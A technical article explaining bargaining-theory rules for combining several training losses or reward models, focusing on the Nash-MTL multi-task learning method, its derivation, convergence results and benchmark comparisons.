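# Bargaining methods for combining reward models and training objectives in machine learning

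## Bargaining solutions and the training problems they are applied to

Bargaining methods are a family of rules for training one machine learning model on several objectives at once. They treat each objective, or each group of people whose feedback shapes the model, as a party to a negotiation, but a computer finds the outcome by solving an optimization problem. The quantity to optimize comes from bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with how people divide the benefits of cooperating.

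Training with several objectives requires a rule for combining them, because ordinary training pushes a model to raise or lower a single number. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose vision system has to find lanes, objects and free space at the same time. Each task has its own loss, a number that measures how badly the model does at it. The most obvious rule, called linear scalarization, is to add the three losses, perhaps with weights, but this lets the largest losses dominate the sum. In the paper's toy problem with two losses of very different size, the larger loss controlled training on the sum, and most runs ended in a lopsided compromise.

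The size of a loss can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, ask whether an improvement of 0.05 in a neural network's entropy is worth 0.05 seconds of extra prediction time, which can't be determined from the two numbers alone. Similarly, if a developer scores a model separately for two groups of users and adds the scores, the total mostly reflects the preferences of the group whose scores spread over a wider range, whether or not its members care more.

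### Nash's problem and his answer

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating, in more than one way, and who each have a veto. His bargaining problem consists of a set of achievable outcomes and a disagreement point. Each outcome is a list of utilities, with one number per party for how much that party likes the outcome. The disagreement point lists the utilities the parties get if they fail to agree. Nash assumed that the set is bounded and includes its edge, so that a best point exists. He also assumed that it is convex, meaning that any point on the straight line between two achievable outcomes is achievable too, since the parties can reach it by tossing a suitably weighted coin. A solution is a rule that picks one outcome from every such problem.

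Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

maximize (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), with u₁ > d₁ and u₂ > d₂.

With more parties, the product has one factor for each party's gain. Maximizing it is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is how the rule usually appears in machine learning. The logarithms make it easier to see that raising one party's gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 10 to 20.

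Nash illustrates the product rule with a trade between Bill and Jack, who own nine small goods between them and have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Maximizing the total gain instead would leave the ball with Bill, who values it at 2, while Jack values it at only 1. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56.

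The product looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only this one meets them all. Textbooks now list four:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another one would make some party better off and no party worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
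- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks an outcome from a large set, and the set then shrinks but still contains that outcome, the rule picks it again.
- Invariance to affine transformations: if one party's utility, fallback included, gets multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it, the rule still picks the same real-world outcome.

In his 1950 paper, Nash numbers only the first three as assumptions about the solution and makes the fourth part of the set-up. He derives utilities from people's choices among gambles, which determine a utility function u only up to au + b, where a > 0. He sets utility to zero at the point of no cooperation and leaves its unit arbitrary.

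The proof rescales both utilities so that the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point becomes (1, 1) and the disagreement point becomes (0, 0). No achievable outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix it with (1, 1), and a mixture close enough to (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts (1, 1) having the largest product. The set of achievable outcomes therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Pareto optimality and symmetry make (1, 1) the only possible solution for the square. Since the achievable set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), it has the same solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

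### Three other rules

Twenty-five years later, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule first finds the most each party could gain without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. It then gives every party the same fraction of their maximum gain, making that fraction as large as possible. On a graph, the solution is where the line from the disagreement point to the point at which everyone gets their maximum (usually out of reach) meets the edge of the achievable set. The rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since an option that nobody chooses can still change the outcome by raising someone's maximum.

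The egalitarian rule, which machine learning papers usually call max-min, maximizes the smallest gain. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the gains. When applied to losses, the utilitarian rule is linear scalarization with equal weights.

Many training methods simplify Nash's rule by dropping the disagreement point and multiplying the utilities themselves, a product called Nash welfare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI training aggregates human judgments, gives a minimal example. One response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two have the same total utility, but for one person from each half the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare is higher for the first response. However, because Nash welfare uses utilities measured from zero, adding a constant to one person's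 utility can change which response has the higher Nash welfare.

### The same pie under four rules

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates the differences with a numerical example in which two parties divide a pie. The first gets a share x and has utility x. The second gets the rest and has utility √(1−x), so it gains less from each additional slice. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

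The sum x + √(1−x) is largest at x = 0.75, and the product x√(1−x) is largest at x = 2/3, where 2(1−x) = x. The most either party could get is the whole pie, which is worth 1 to each, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule equalizes their utilities. Setting x = √(1−x) gives x ≈ 0.618. The egalitarian rule gives the same split here only because the two maximum utilities are equal.

Measuring the first party's utility in units half the size changes its value from x to 2x, but the pie and the preferences stay the same. In a separate change to the original problem, the second party has a fallback worth 0.5.

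| Rule | First party's share x | After doubling the first party's units | With a fallback of 0.5 for the second party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0.750 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.411 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.406 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.390 | 0.323 |

Doubling the numbers used to measure the first party's gain doubles every Nash product, so the Nash solution stays the same. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also stays the same, because the first party's gain and its maximum gain both double, leaving their ratio unchanged. But maximizing the sum now favors the first party and leaves the second with one sixteenth of the pie. Under the egalitarian rule, the first party loses more than a third of its share because its measured gains are now larger.

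The last column shows that the outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point, which somebody has to choose. Giving the second party a better fallback moves the outcomes of all three gain-based rules in its favour. The sum rule still selects 0.75, where the second party gets exactly its fallback of 0.5 and so gains nothing from the agreement. Binois and colleagues warn that the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome depends strongly on the disagreement point, and Garrido-Merchán remarks that designers of learning systems usually leave it implicit.

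The protection against rescaling also covers only multiplying by a constant or adding one, not nonlinear transformations. When Binois and colleagues replaced one of two objectives with its logarithm, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selected a different compromise, even though the set of Pareto optimal designs was the same. They addressed this by using something close to ranks, which stay the same under any increasing transformation.

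### Whether the units mean anything

Whether scale invariance is desirable, and whether the sum and the egalitarian rule are defective for lacking it, depends on what the utilities represent. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two traditions. In one, which goes back to Nash, the size of a utility has no meaning across people, so adding or equalizing utilities makes no sense. In the other, utilities represent something on a common scale, such as willingness to pay, so adding or equalizing them is reasonable, and a rule that ignores scale discards information about who cares more. Rachmilevitch also offers a moral interpretation of scale invariance, in which nobody should get a worse deal merely because the other side's willingness to pay is more intense.

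Ignoring scale is fairly easy to justify for training losses, since a developer can change a loss's units with one line of code. Even so, Navon and colleagues call this axiom the only one of the four that is not natural for a set of tasks, and they defend it on the practical grounds that it prevents a single task from dominating. Ignoring scale is harder to justify for human feedback, because people's preferences differ in intensity and a developer may well want to count that.

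Rachmilevitch credits the economist John Harsanyi with showing that every two-party problem has some choice of units in which the sum and the egalitarian rule pick the same outcome. That outcome is Nash's. In the pie example, multiplying the first party's utility by 1.5 and the second's by about 1.73 makes both rules give x = 0.667. Each multiplier is one divided by that party's gain at the Nash solution. Nash's rule can therefore be read as a weighted sum in which the problem determines the weights, which a practitioner would otherwise tune by hand.

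### Multi-task learning and human feedback

Most of the bargaining problems arise in two kinds of training. One is multi-task learning, in which a single model trains on several tasks, each with its own loss. Each loss has a gradient, which points in the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters a small step the other way. With several tasks, the usual procedure combines the gradients into one before taking the step. The gradients may point in conflicting directions, or one may be much longer than the rest. Training can get stuck at a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero and no small step improves every task.

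The other kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to imitate good human-written answers. They then show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use their choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model (the "policy") by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well.

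The second stage normally rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ a function of the difference in their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards mean a coin flip, and a difference of 1 means about 73%. The third stage maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty:

maximize E[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

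The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model from the first stage, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because a reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far can score well by exploiting its errors. In the ideal case, each answer's probability under the optimal policy is proportional to its probability under π_ref times exp(r/τ). Adding a constant to the reward therefore changes nothing, and doubling the reward has the same effect as halving τ. The scale of a single reward only affects how hard the policy is trained, but when there are several rewards, scale also determines whose reward counts for more.

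Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model, and that is already a way of settling disagreements. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. Such a ranking favours broadly acceptable answers over ones with both strong support and strong opposition. Bargaining methods keep separate rewards for separate people or groups and combine them by an explicit rule. (A method with a similar name is a different idea: the "Nash learning from human feedback" of Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, seeks the equilibrium of a competitive game between two policies, in which one policy's win is the other's loss.)

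### What comparisons leave open

Separate reward models raise the question of units again, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only differences between rewards. As Liu and colleagues note, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how well the model fits. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, which is a problem for any rule that multiplies rewards together.

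The scale of the rewards depends on an assumption about noise in annotators' judgments. One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula is to suppose that an annotator perceives each answer's reward with some random noise and picks whichever looks better. The formula fixes the size of that noise, which is why doubling all the rewards changes the predicted probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this explicit by deriving Bradley-Terry from a more general model, with the scale of the noise set to one. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), Fang, Han and colleagues study a model without this convention, in which each answer has a mean reward and its own amount of noise. They prove that multiplying all the means and all the noise by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

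Suppose 73% of one group and 95% of another prefer answer A to answer B. Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group gives reward differences of about 1 and about 2.9. The second group may feel more strongly, or its annotators may just have been more careful or more alike. The fitted rewards don't show which explanation is right, but summing them treats the larger difference as a stronger preference either way.

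Better data would help. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per annotator, a population in which everybody is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell them apart and to optimize any welfare rule. Fang and colleagues add labels that record whether an answer clears each of two fixed quality thresholds, and they prove that these labels are enough to identify both the reward and the noise. The labels only partly solve the problem of comparing groups, because two groups may not mean the same thing by "good".

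### Bargaining over steps and bargaining over final models

Bargaining can enter training at two places, and the choice strongly affects how a method behaves. One option is to bargain over every update. The possible outcomes are then small steps in the parameters, a party's utility is how much the step lowers its loss, to first order, and the disagreement point is to stay put. Navon and colleagues set up multi-task learning this way. The steps fill a ball and utilities are linear in the step, so the achievable set is convex, as Nash's assumptions require. Adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient, so it doesn't affect the bargain.

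The alternative is to bargain over the finished model. Garrido-Merchán interprets the bargaining problem for reinforcement learning this way, so that each achievable outcome is a list of the expected rewards a policy would earn from the different parties. If policies can be mixed, this set of outcomes is convex too, because choosing at random between two policies for each answer can give any weighted average of their expected rewards. There is no obvious disagreement point. It could be the reference model's reward for each party, in which case any constant added to a party's reward cancels. Binois and colleagues, who choose among complete designs and network configurations, describe another standard choice, which is the worst value each objective takes among the Pareto optimal options.

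A series of fair steps may not produce a fair model, because the disagreement point moves with the parameters. A task that has already improved a great deal counts at the next step as if it had gained nothing. Bargaining over the final policy accounts for each party's total gain, but requires estimating that gain. If training starts at the reference model and the reference model is also the disagreement point, every gain is initially zero and the logarithm that Nash's rule maximizes is undefined.

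## Nash-MTL: tasks that bargain over each gradient step

Nash-MTL, a multi-task learning method by Navon and colleagues, treats each training step as a new bargaining problem over how to update the parameters that the tasks share. It leaves out parameters that belong to only one task because they don't affect the other tasks' losses.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of task i's loss at the current parameters, and let d be the vector that training will subtract from them. The possible steps form a ball containing every d of length at most ε, where ε is small. Setting d = 0 leaves the parameters unchanged. Task i's utility is the inner product gᵢᵀd.

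*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses a different fallback. It first treats the objectives as competing players and trains until they are close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. That equilibrium is then the disagreement point for a cooperative phase.

### From the product of gains to an equation for the weights

Staying put gives every task a utility of zero, so with K tasks Nash's rule picks the d in the ball that maximizes

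log(g₁ᵀd) + … + log(g_Kᵀd), with every gᵢᵀd > 0.

If every task gains from some d, every task gains more from a longer d in the same direction, so the best d lies on the surface of the ball. At the best point on a sphere, the gradient of the objective has to point straight outward, along d. Otherwise, sliding a little along the surface would improve the objective. The gradient of the sum of logarithms is Σ gᵢ/(gᵢᵀd), so for some positive number λ,

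Σ gᵢ/(gᵢᵀd) = λd.

The bargained direction is therefore a weighted sum of the task gradients. The length of d can wait, because the learning rate sets it later, so Navon and colleagues take λ = 1. Writing αᵢ for task i's weight gives d = Σ αⱼgⱼ and gᵢᵀd = 1/αᵢ. With the gradients as the columns of a matrix G, the two conditions combine into

GᵀGα = 1/α,

where 1/α means the reciprocal of each entry. GᵀG contains only the inner products between pairs of gradients, so there are K equations in K unknowns, however many parameters the model has.

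For a single task, the equation reads

αᵢ‖gᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ αⱼgⱼᵀgᵢ = 1/αᵢ.

The sum over the other tasks measures how much they help or hinder task i. If all the gradients are perpendicular, the sum is zero and αᵢ = 1/‖gᵢ‖, so the rule scales every gradient to length one and adds them up. If the other tasks hinder task i, the sum is negative and αᵢ has to be larger for the two sides to balance; if they help, αᵢ is smaller.

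Multiplying a loss by 10 makes its gradient 10 times as long and its weight a tenth as large, so d stays the same. Within one step of Nash-MTL, replacing a loss with its logarithm, or with any other smooth increasing function of it, also leaves d unchanged, because this only multiplies the gradient by a positive number. This protection is broader than the one *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) describes for Nash's solution, which covers only affine changes. Taking a logarithm did change the outcome for Binois and colleagues because their parties bargained over the values of the objectives, whereas the tasks in Nash-MTL bargain over gradients.

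### Two worked examples

Suppose two tasks have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−6, 8). The second is 10 times as long as the first, and the two conflict because their inner product is −6. Their plain sum is (−5, 8). Subtracting it from the parameters raises the first loss, because g₁ᵀ(−5, 8) = −5.

The bargaining equations are α₁ − 6α₂ = 1/α₁ and −6α₁ + 100α₂ = 1/α₂. Multiplying the first by α₁ and the second by α₂ gives α₁² − 6α₁α₂ = 1 and 100α₂² − 6α₁α₂ = 1, so α₁ = 10α₂. Then 40α₂² = 1, which gives α₂ ≈ 0.158 and α₁ ≈ 1.58. The direction is about (0.63, 1.26), which is proportional to (0.4, 0.8). Along this direction, the first loss falls by 0.63 and the second by 6.3, which are equal decreases relative to the lengths of their gradients.

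With two tasks, the bargaining solution always amounts to scaling both gradients to length one and adding them, as Navon and colleagues note. Here that gives (1, 0) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8).

Other rules combine the same pair of gradients differently. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) applies the max-min rule to each step. Quinton and Rey (2024) propose UPGrad in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*. UPGrad replaces each gradient with the nearest direction that harms no task, then averages the results. The table compares steps of length one.

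| Rule | Direction | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−0.53, 0.85) | −0.53 | 9.96 |
| UPGrad | (0.08, 1.00) | 0.08 | 7.53 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.45 | 4.47 |
| MGDA (max-min) | (0.75, 0.66) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Dividing the second loss by 10 makes all four rules produce (0.45, 0.89), which only Nash-MTL produced before. UPGrad avoids harming the first task, but the longer gradient still largely determines the direction. Quinton and Rey consider this an advantage. In ordinary gradient descent a small gradient produces a small update, so they want each gradient to contribute in proportion to its length. Navon and colleagues oppose this because they fear that one task will dominate.

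Conflict between two tasks is mutual, so it raises both weights by the same factor (1.58 in the example). With three tasks, it can shift weight from one to another. Suppose three tasks have gradients of length one. Tasks 1 and 2 mostly agree, with an inner product of 0.5, and task 3 has an inner product of −0.5 with each of them. A step of length one along the plain sum lowers the three losses by 0.71, 0.71 and 0. Nash-MTL gives task 3 a weight of 1.73 and the others 1.15 each, and a step of the same length lowers the losses by 0.50, 0.50 and 0.33. The max-min rule would lower each by 0.43. As in the pie example, the result of Nash's rule is between those of the other two, and task 3 still gains less than the others.

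### Solving for the weights

Nash-MTL has to solve GᵀGα = 1/α during training, possibly at every step, so Navon and colleagues look for a fast approximation. They write βᵢ for task i's progress, gᵢᵀGα, so an exact solution has αᵢβᵢ = 1 for every task. They relax this condition to αᵢβᵢ ≥ 1, which makes the set of allowed weights convex, and within that set they minimize the total progress Σβᵢ. They minimize the total because this tends to push each βᵢ down to its lower limit of 1/αᵢ, where the equation holds. In many cases this convex problem already gives the exact answer.

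For the remaining cases they add Σ log(αᵢβᵢ) to the objective. Given the constraint, this term can't be negative, and it is zero only at an exact solution. But the term is concave, so the problem is no longer convex. They replace the term with its linear approximation at the latest solution, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat up to 20 times. They prove that the objective never increases from one round to the next.

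The extra rounds help little. On a three-task dataset of indoor scenes, one round solved the equation in 91.5% of training steps and 20 rounds solved it in 93.5%, but the trained model did not improve significantly. Even when the approximation fails to solve the equation, αᵢβᵢ ≥ 1 guarantees that every task makes some progress.

Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, derive many such rules from a common optimization problem and its dual. Applied to Nash's sum of logarithms, their duality formula gives a single convex problem for the weights:

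minimize ½‖Gα‖² − Σ log αᵢ.

Setting its derivative to zero gives GᵀGα = 1/α. The logarithms push every weight up, and the squared length of Gα holds the weights down. The equation has exactly one solution unless the current point is Pareto stationary. At a Pareto stationary point, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the weights can grow in those proportions without making Gα longer, and no solution exists.

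### A step that doesn't shrink

The length of the bargained update follows directly from the equation for the weights:

‖d‖² = αᵀGᵀGα = Σ αᵢ × (1/αᵢ) = K.

With K tasks, d always has length √K. *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024) proves this and derives a lower bound on the weights from it. If no gradient is longer than σ, no task's progress can exceed √K·σ, so no weight can fall below 1/(√K·σ), but there is no corresponding upper bound.

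For two tasks whose gradients have cosine c (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they are exactly opposed), the weights are

αᵢ = 1/(‖gᵢ‖√(1 + c)).

At c = −0.6, as in the example above, each weight is 1.58 times what it would be for perpendicular gradients. At c = −0.99 the factor is 10, and at c = −0.9999 it is 100. The update still has length √2, but it is almost perpendicular to both gradients. It therefore barely lowers either loss to first order, and the curvature of the losses, which the bargaining solution doesn't account for, can easily raise them.

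The problem is easiest to see with a single task, where Nash-MTL just scales the gradient to length one. With the loss x²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 at each step, so x converges to zero. Starting from x = 0.25, the fixed-length update moves x to 0.15 and then 0.05, after which x alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 and never reaches the minimum at zero.

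Hu and colleagues report that the official code limits the update to length 1. This doesn't help near a solution, because the update's length of √K is always above the limit when there are two or more tasks, so the code only replaces one constant length with another. LibMTL, a software library of multi-task training methods, also sets the limit to 1 by default.

A learning-rate schedule can shrink the steps instead. Navon and colleagues halved the learning rate midway through training in their scene-understanding experiments, and in their molecule experiments they reduced it whenever the validation score stopped improving. They also used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients. Adam already removes much of the information in a gradient's length, so a constant length probably does less harm with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

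Quinton and Rey tried a harder case, treating each of the 32 images in a training batch as a separate task. They note that gradients usually conflict more in this setting than in multi-task learning. Even with the learning rate tuned for every method, Nash-MTL classified only 31% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 48% for the plain average.

### Convergence with independent gradients

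Navon and colleagues prove that Nash-MTL converges if the learning rate shrinks as the task weights grow. They assume that each loss has a lower bound, that its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance the parameters move, and that the parameter values that keep the loss below any given level form a bounded set. They also assume that the task gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, at every point that training visits or approaches, except Pareto stationary points.

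Under these assumptions, a step with learning rate μ changes loss i by at most

−μ/αᵢ + μ²LK/2.

The first term is the decrease predicted by the gradient, and the second is the largest increase that curvature can add. Loss i is guaranteed to fall only if μ is below 2/(LKαᵢ), so a larger weight requires a smaller step, and any fixed learning rate eventually becomes too large. The theorem sets the learning rate to the smallest value of 1/(LKαᵢ) across the tasks, so every loss falls at every step.

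Because the losses have a lower bound, they can't keep falling by a fixed amount, so the learning rate must go to zero, which requires at least one weight to grow without limit. The resulting progress on the tasks, GᵀGα = 1/α, still stays bounded. This is possible only if GᵀG approaches a singular matrix, which means that the gradients become linearly dependent in the limit. By assumption, this happens only at a Pareto stationary point. So every loss converges, and the parameters repeatedly come arbitrarily close to some Pareto stationary point.

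Navon and colleagues checked the independence assumption by tracking the smallest singular value of GᵀG, which is zero when the gradients are dependent. It stayed fairly large for the three indoor-scene tasks but fell to about 10⁻⁸ when a network learned 11 properties of molecules. This value also falls when the gradients get shorter, so the drop doesn't prove that they became nearly dependent.

If the losses are also convex, the parameters themselves converge. Navon and colleagues slightly overstate this when they say the limit is Pareto optimal. Hu and colleagues cite an older result that, for convex losses, a Pareto stationary point is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other point improves every loss at once. Strict convexity guarantees full Pareto optimality.

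A pair of losses that Quinton and Rey use, x₁² and x₂², illustrates the gap. Only the origin is Pareto optimal, but every point on either axis is Pareto stationary, because one of the gradients is zero there. The gradients are perpendicular, so Nash-MTL moves both coordinates toward zero by equal amounts. With the theorem's learning rate, training that starts at (1, 3) goes to (0.5, 2.5), then (0.25, 2.25), and so on toward (0, 2). At that point the first loss is zero and the second is 4, although moving to the origin would remove the second loss at no cost to the first. (Adding a penalty to each loss far from the origin would satisfy the boundedness assumption without changing this path.)

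With a fixed learning rate, training generally gets past this obstacle by accident, because the first coordinate overshoots zero and flips back and forth. Its gradient never quite vanishes, so the second coordinate keeps falling. Quinton and Rey found that MGDA and two other methods, but not Nash-MTL, stop short of the origin from some starting points.

### Nash-MTL* and convergence without independence

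Hu and colleagues propose dividing the weights by their sum, which makes d a weighted average of the gradients. They call this version Nash-MTL*. The direction stays the same, but the length becomes √K/Σαᵢ, which goes to zero as the weights grow. In the two-task example, the length falls from 1.41 to 0.81.

This version converges without the assumption of independent gradients. Let λᵢ be the new weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Since every task makes progress along d, counting each task's progress in full gives at least as much as counting only the fraction λᵢ of it:

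Σ gᵢᵀd ≥ Σ λᵢgᵢᵀd = ‖d‖².

The left side is the rate at which the sum of the losses, F, falls along d. If L now bounds how quickly the gradient of F changes, a constant learning rate of 1/L lowers F by at least ‖d‖²/(2L) at each step. If F starts at F₀ and can't go below zero, after T steps the shortest update so far has length at most √(2LF₀/T). A weighted average of the gradients can't be shorter than the shortest such average, which is zero exactly at Pareto stationary points. Training therefore approaches Pareto stationarity at a rate of 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

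The argument doesn't require independent gradients or bounded sets of parameters. It applies to any rule that averages the gradients and never moves against any of them, including MGDA. However, its conclusion covers only the gradients. Without bounded sets, the parameters could keep drifting while the gradients shrink toward zero.

Removing the independence assumption allows two tasks to be identical, an edge case that Navon and colleagues wanted to exclude. The bargain still has a solution, but the copy counts as an additional party. Listing a task twice therefore gives it more influence, although multiplying its loss does not. If the first task in the two-task example appears twice, a step of length one lowers its loss by 0.56 instead of 0.45 and the second task's loss by 3.23 instead of 4.47.

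Nash-MTL* also loses part of the scale invariance. Dividing the second loss by 10 leaves the direction of the update unchanged but cuts its length from 0.81 to 0.45. The units of a loss therefore affect how fast training goes, but not how the tasks share the progress from a step. A task that is nearly finished has a very short gradient and hence a very large weight, which shrinks the whole update. On the losses x₁² and x₂², Nash-MTL* with a small constant learning rate starts at (1, 3) and stalls at (0, 2). This is consistent with the convergence theorem, since (0, 2) is Pareto stationary.

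The experiments support the diagnosis of overshooting. Hu and colleagues ran every method on full batches without momentum, so that neither noise nor the optimizer would obscure the effect. On a synthetic problem with two objectives, plain Nash-MTL seemed to converge faster than Nash-MTL*, but only because its constant-length updates amounted to a larger learning rate. After rescaling, all the methods approached stationarity at similar rates.

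The difference was larger when Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One objective was accuracy. The other two penalized differences between demographic groups in how often the model predicted a high income, one among people who had a high income and the other among people who didn't. Nash-MTL* trained smoothly, and the distance from Pareto stationarity went to zero for every method except plain Nash-MTL, which kept overshooting. Plain Nash-MTL was so unstable that they left it out of their table of results.

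Nash-MTL* trained smoothly, but DualProj did better on this task. DualProj takes the plain average of the gradients and moves it to the nearest direction that harms no objective. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 76.2% for Nash-MTL*. The gap between the groups among high earners was 54 percentage points with DualProj and 59 with Nash-MTL*, and DualProj also had the smaller gap among people with lower incomes. These averages cover only four runs, and Hu and colleagues designed the experiments to test their theory rather than to rank methods.

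They also tested the effect of a malicious party. Ten clients with different subsets of CIFAR-10 trained a shared model, and at each step an attacker submitted a randomly chosen client's gradient with its sign reversed and a little noise added. Nash's rule requires every party to gain, so the attacker effectively has a veto. The two opposed gradients get very large weights, and dividing by the sum of the weights leaves a very short update. Average accuracy with Nash-MTL* was 43%, compared with 54% without an attacker. MGDA dropped to 21%, while rescaled versions of UPGrad and DualProj stayed at about 51%.

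## How gradient bargaining compares with summing the losses

Navon and colleagues compare a shared model with separate models, one for each task. They score a multi-task method by its average drop, which is the percentage by which the shared model does worse, averaged over a dataset's metrics. A negative drop means that the shared model does better on average. In 2022, Nash-MTL beat the plain sum of the losses by a wide margin on this measure. Later experiments showed that the margin depends on how carefully researchers tune the sum and how different the tasks are.

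### The original experiments

Navon and colleagues used three supervised datasets. QM9 contains about 130,000 small molecules, and the model predicts 11 properties of each. NYUv2 contains 1,449 images of indoor scenes, and the model labels every pixel with one of 13 classes, estimates its depth, and predicts the surface normal (the direction the surface faces). Cityscapes contains 5,000 street scenes, and the model only labels pixels and estimates depth. On each dataset, every method trained the same network and was run three times. On QM9, Navon and colleagues also rescaled all the targets to the same spread and searched for each method's best learning rate.

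| Average drop (lower is better) | QM9 | NYUv2 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 177.6% | 5.59% | 22.60% |
| Sum of the losses' logarithms | 77.8% | 4.39% | 14.11% |
| MGDA (max-min) | 120.5% | 1.38% | 44.14% |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0% | −4.04% | 6.82% |

Nash-MTL had the lowest drop of all the methods on QM9 and NYUv2. On Cityscapes it came second to uncertainty weighting (5.89%), which sets each task's weight from an estimate of how uncertain the task is.

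Each average depends heavily on one property or task. On QM9, more than half of Nash-MTL's 62% average drop comes from the property that measures how far a molecule's electrons spread out, because Nash-MTL's error on it was almost five times that of a separate model. Without that property, the average drop is about 30% for Nash-MTL, 76% for the sum of logarithms and 102% for the plain sum. The NYUv2 figure averages nine metrics, five of which concern surface normals, the task on which the plain sum did worst. If each task counted equally, the plain sum would do slightly better than separate models (−0.9%) and Nash-MTL would do better still (−7.6%).

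The fourth experiment used MT10, a reinforcement learning benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window. Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as ten separate models (90%), while a shared model trained in the ordinary way succeeded 49% of the time. Each figure is an average over ten runs, each scored at its best point during training. But Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, could not reproduce the 91%. They use 80%, from another group's rerun, with a standard error of 13 points. By that figure, Nash-MTL does about as well as several competitors.

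### Scale or conflict

Unlike the plain sum, Nash-MTL ignores the scale of each loss and adjusts the weights when gradients conflict. Summing the logarithms of the losses only removes the effect of scale, since multiplying a loss by 10 just adds a constant to its logarithm. On QM9, summing the logarithms achieved 86% of Nash-MTL's improvement over the plain sum, which Navon and colleagues take as a sign that scale invariance helps. But the share falls to 36% without the outlying molecular property, and it is 54% on Cityscapes and only 12% on NYUv2.

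These percentages don't cleanly separate the effect of scale from the effect of conflict, because the logarithm rescales gradients differently from Nash-MTL. It divides each gradient by the current loss, so a task gains weight as its loss approaches zero, even if its gradient is large. On QM9, the sum of logarithms beat separate models on four energy properties by 6% to 17%, but its error on the dipole moment was 4.6 times theirs.

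The source of Nash-MTL's advantage is clearer on Cityscapes, which has only two tasks. With two tasks, the method just adds the normalized gradients, whether or not they conflict. Its advantage of nearly 16 points over the plain sum must therefore come from rescaling the gradients, or perhaps from the constant length of its steps.

The length of the update may matter more than one would expect. IMTL-G chooses the direction that makes the same angle with every gradient. With two tasks, Nash-MTL chooses the same direction but a different length. Navon and colleagues ran IMTL-G on gradients taken at the network's shared features, as its designers recommend, and its drop on Cityscapes was 11.1%. They report that it did even worse with the gradients of the shared parameters, which Nash-MTL uses.

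### The cost of separate gradients

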